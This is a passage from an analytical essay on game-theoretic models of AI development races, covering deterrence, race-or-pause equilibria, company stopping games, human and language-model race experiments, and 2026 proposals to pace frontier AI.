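A threat is more believable if the state making it would lose little by carrying it out, but under Powell's condition that state also has reason to act over small shifts in power. If stopping East would lose West 2 percent of what is at stake, a rise of just over two percentage points in East's chance of winning would be enough for West to act. West might then disable projects that East regards as ordinary research. It might also have to do so repeatedly, since a disabled project can start again, and East could retaliate.

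The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas the trigger here would be research that approaches a threshold nobody has defined.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny calling for attacks. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, as Cold War analysts did, and that states could make it stable through careful maintenance. That is a fair defense of their intentions, but careful maintenance would require states to agree on which projects are unacceptable and to check one another's work. States that could do both might be able to agree on limits without threatening attacks.

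### Race or pause

A rival that cannot stop the leader can still try to overtake it. In an influential 2016 model of such races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the chance of disaster in that model depends on the teams' research capability, their hostility to one another and what they know. One of the model's best-known results is that knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger.

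Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A win by a state that raced carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both, while a win by a state that paused is always safe. Each state's payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − *W* for a safe loss and −*C* for a catastrophe, where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe.

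If both states make the same choice, the more capable one wins with probability

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. This is Hirshleifer's difference form, with 1/σ in place of *k*. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *b* = exp(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

A state whose own chance of winning is *q* when both choose alike prefers to pause beside a pausing rival if

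*C* > (*W*/0.15)(1 − 1/*b*)(1 − *q*) − 1

and prefers to pause even if its rival races when

*C* > (0.85*W*/0.15)(*b* − 1)(1 − *q*) − 1

The table applies these formulas to two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state does best by copying the other, so both racing and both pausing are equilibria. Which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other. Restraint becomes easier when losing is less bad or when extra speed is less certain to bring victory.

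Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose that *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both chose alike. The leader then prefers to pause whenever *C* is above about 1, whatever its rival does, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

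Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their evidence shows growing concern, but it does not establish whether any government's *C* is near 1 or near 9. The model's "pause" is closer to slow, safe development than to a real moratorium, because even when both states pause, one eventually wins and gains the winner's advantage.

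### Companies that can watch each other

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses once and cannot react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can respond to each other over time. Each improves its technology at the same speed until it chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. While either is still developing, a disaster may end both companies' profits. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

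If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the point where the danger of going further outweighs the gain from advancing alone. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. Competing companies still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

Slow news that a rival has stopped can remove this limit. If we take the unit of time in one of the paper's examples to be a year, development causes disaster at a rate of 1 per year, so a race would have a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within a year. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if that news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop.

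Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company fears its rival may be unwilling to ever stop, and news takes two years on average. If a company thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is an endless race. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. At 50 percent, two companies that are both willing to stop will race forever at most 4 percent of the time. The thresholds are this low because of the high level of danger assumed.

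Faster news about a rival can also make restraint harder. If each company sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, both can agree to stop together when news of what the other is doing takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. With faster news, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Restraint becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about seven months, because a company that stops first then loses less.

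Real companies can restart a project. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, allows for this by letting each company choose a speed between zero and a maximum and change it at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed. The companies risk a shared disaster only while the more advanced one is ahead of safety. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety.

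Suppose full-speed development makes a company's profits grow by 50 percent a year and its rival's shrink by 40 percent, and the yearly risk is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. If both race, each company's profits grow by 10 percent a year. If safety moves at half speed and both companies pace, they grow by 5 percent. A risk below 5 percent a year is therefore too small to sustain pacing. A company that slows alone loses 25 percentage points of growth, so racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is above 25 percent. The table shows how both thresholds fall as safety work speeds up.

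| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Pacing cannot last if the yearly risk is below | Racing is not an equilibrium if the yearly risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 5% |

Between the limits, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger directly and also means that rivals give up less by showing restraint.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can develop a stronger model internally while appearing to pace. Its rival finds out only when the model is deployed and then starts racing too, but the company that cheated keeps its lead. With *g* at 0.5 and profits discounted at 15 percent a year, pacing can last if the gap between development and deployment is no more than about six months at a yearly risk of 6 percent, or 2.4 years at a risk of 10 percent. Inspection is therefore most valuable when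 companies think the danger is only slightly too large to ignore.

The game probably makes restraint look easier than it is. In the game, a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release, whereas a real one might speed up its owner's research or cause harm inside the company. The maximum speed is also the same for everyone, so a lead does not raise the leader's top speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader waits while its rival catches up, but if technology is already far ahead of safety, waiting is no longer worthwhile and the leader races forever.

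### How people and language models race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race game. In each round, two players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

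The researchers planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful. They found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and people's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The rules may explain the first result. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and expects 99 points when the maximum risk is 90 percent, or 103 when it is 60 percent, so the temptation to take a small lead is almost the same.

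Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. In their fullest statistical model, an Unsafe choice by a rival multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. Being a step ahead reduced those odds by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was barely significant, and it disappeared or reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than it does for the claim in the paper's title. Both findings need a new experiment designed to test them.

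*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with seven language models and extended it to as many as five players. The researchers first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected payoffs. Supplying correct arithmetic or relabeling the two choices sometimes changed the models' later decisions, even though the rules stayed the same.

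Language models that chose Unsafe at similar overall rates responded differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. Adding more players had no consistent effect. A simulated race between language models is therefore weak evidence about how companies or states would behave, and the results are a warning to any company that plans to let such models choose its strategy.

### Proposals to slow down

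At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both meant what they said, their companies were in the range between the two limits in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where each would slow down if it could count on the other to do the same.

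In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That month Amodei called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. Public statements reveal something about each company's preferences, but companies can easily make them and later go back on them, so they reduce distrust only slightly.

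Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is more binding. It outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A government that could block training would let a company slow down without relying on its rivals' promises. It would act as the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack. Evaluators inside laboratories would reduce how long a company could race unseen. In *Racing to Ruin*, quicker news can also tempt companies to wait for others to stop first, but a legal duty that applied to all of them at once would remove that option.

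Cotra worries that a small lead could suddenly grow, and the wait would limit that growth. With a 90-day wait, a rival three months behind could have a comparable model before the leader's research sped up. A rival six months behind would get much less protection. A company that secretly used its new model during the wait would also gain a great deal, so the rule would depend heavily on the evaluators.

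An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If they thought the danger was small, the result could resemble the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races. Waiting two or three months is a modest risk for a leader a year ahead, but it could erase a three-month lead. The July letter's request for an international effort addresses this problem more directly, although the request is for tools rather than an agreement.

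David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Whether he is right depends on whom the rules slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader loses its advantage because it waits while the laggard develops at full speed. A wait that applied only to the strongest models would have a similar effect. Requiring expensive assessments from every developer would instead favor the leader, as any fixed compliance cost does.
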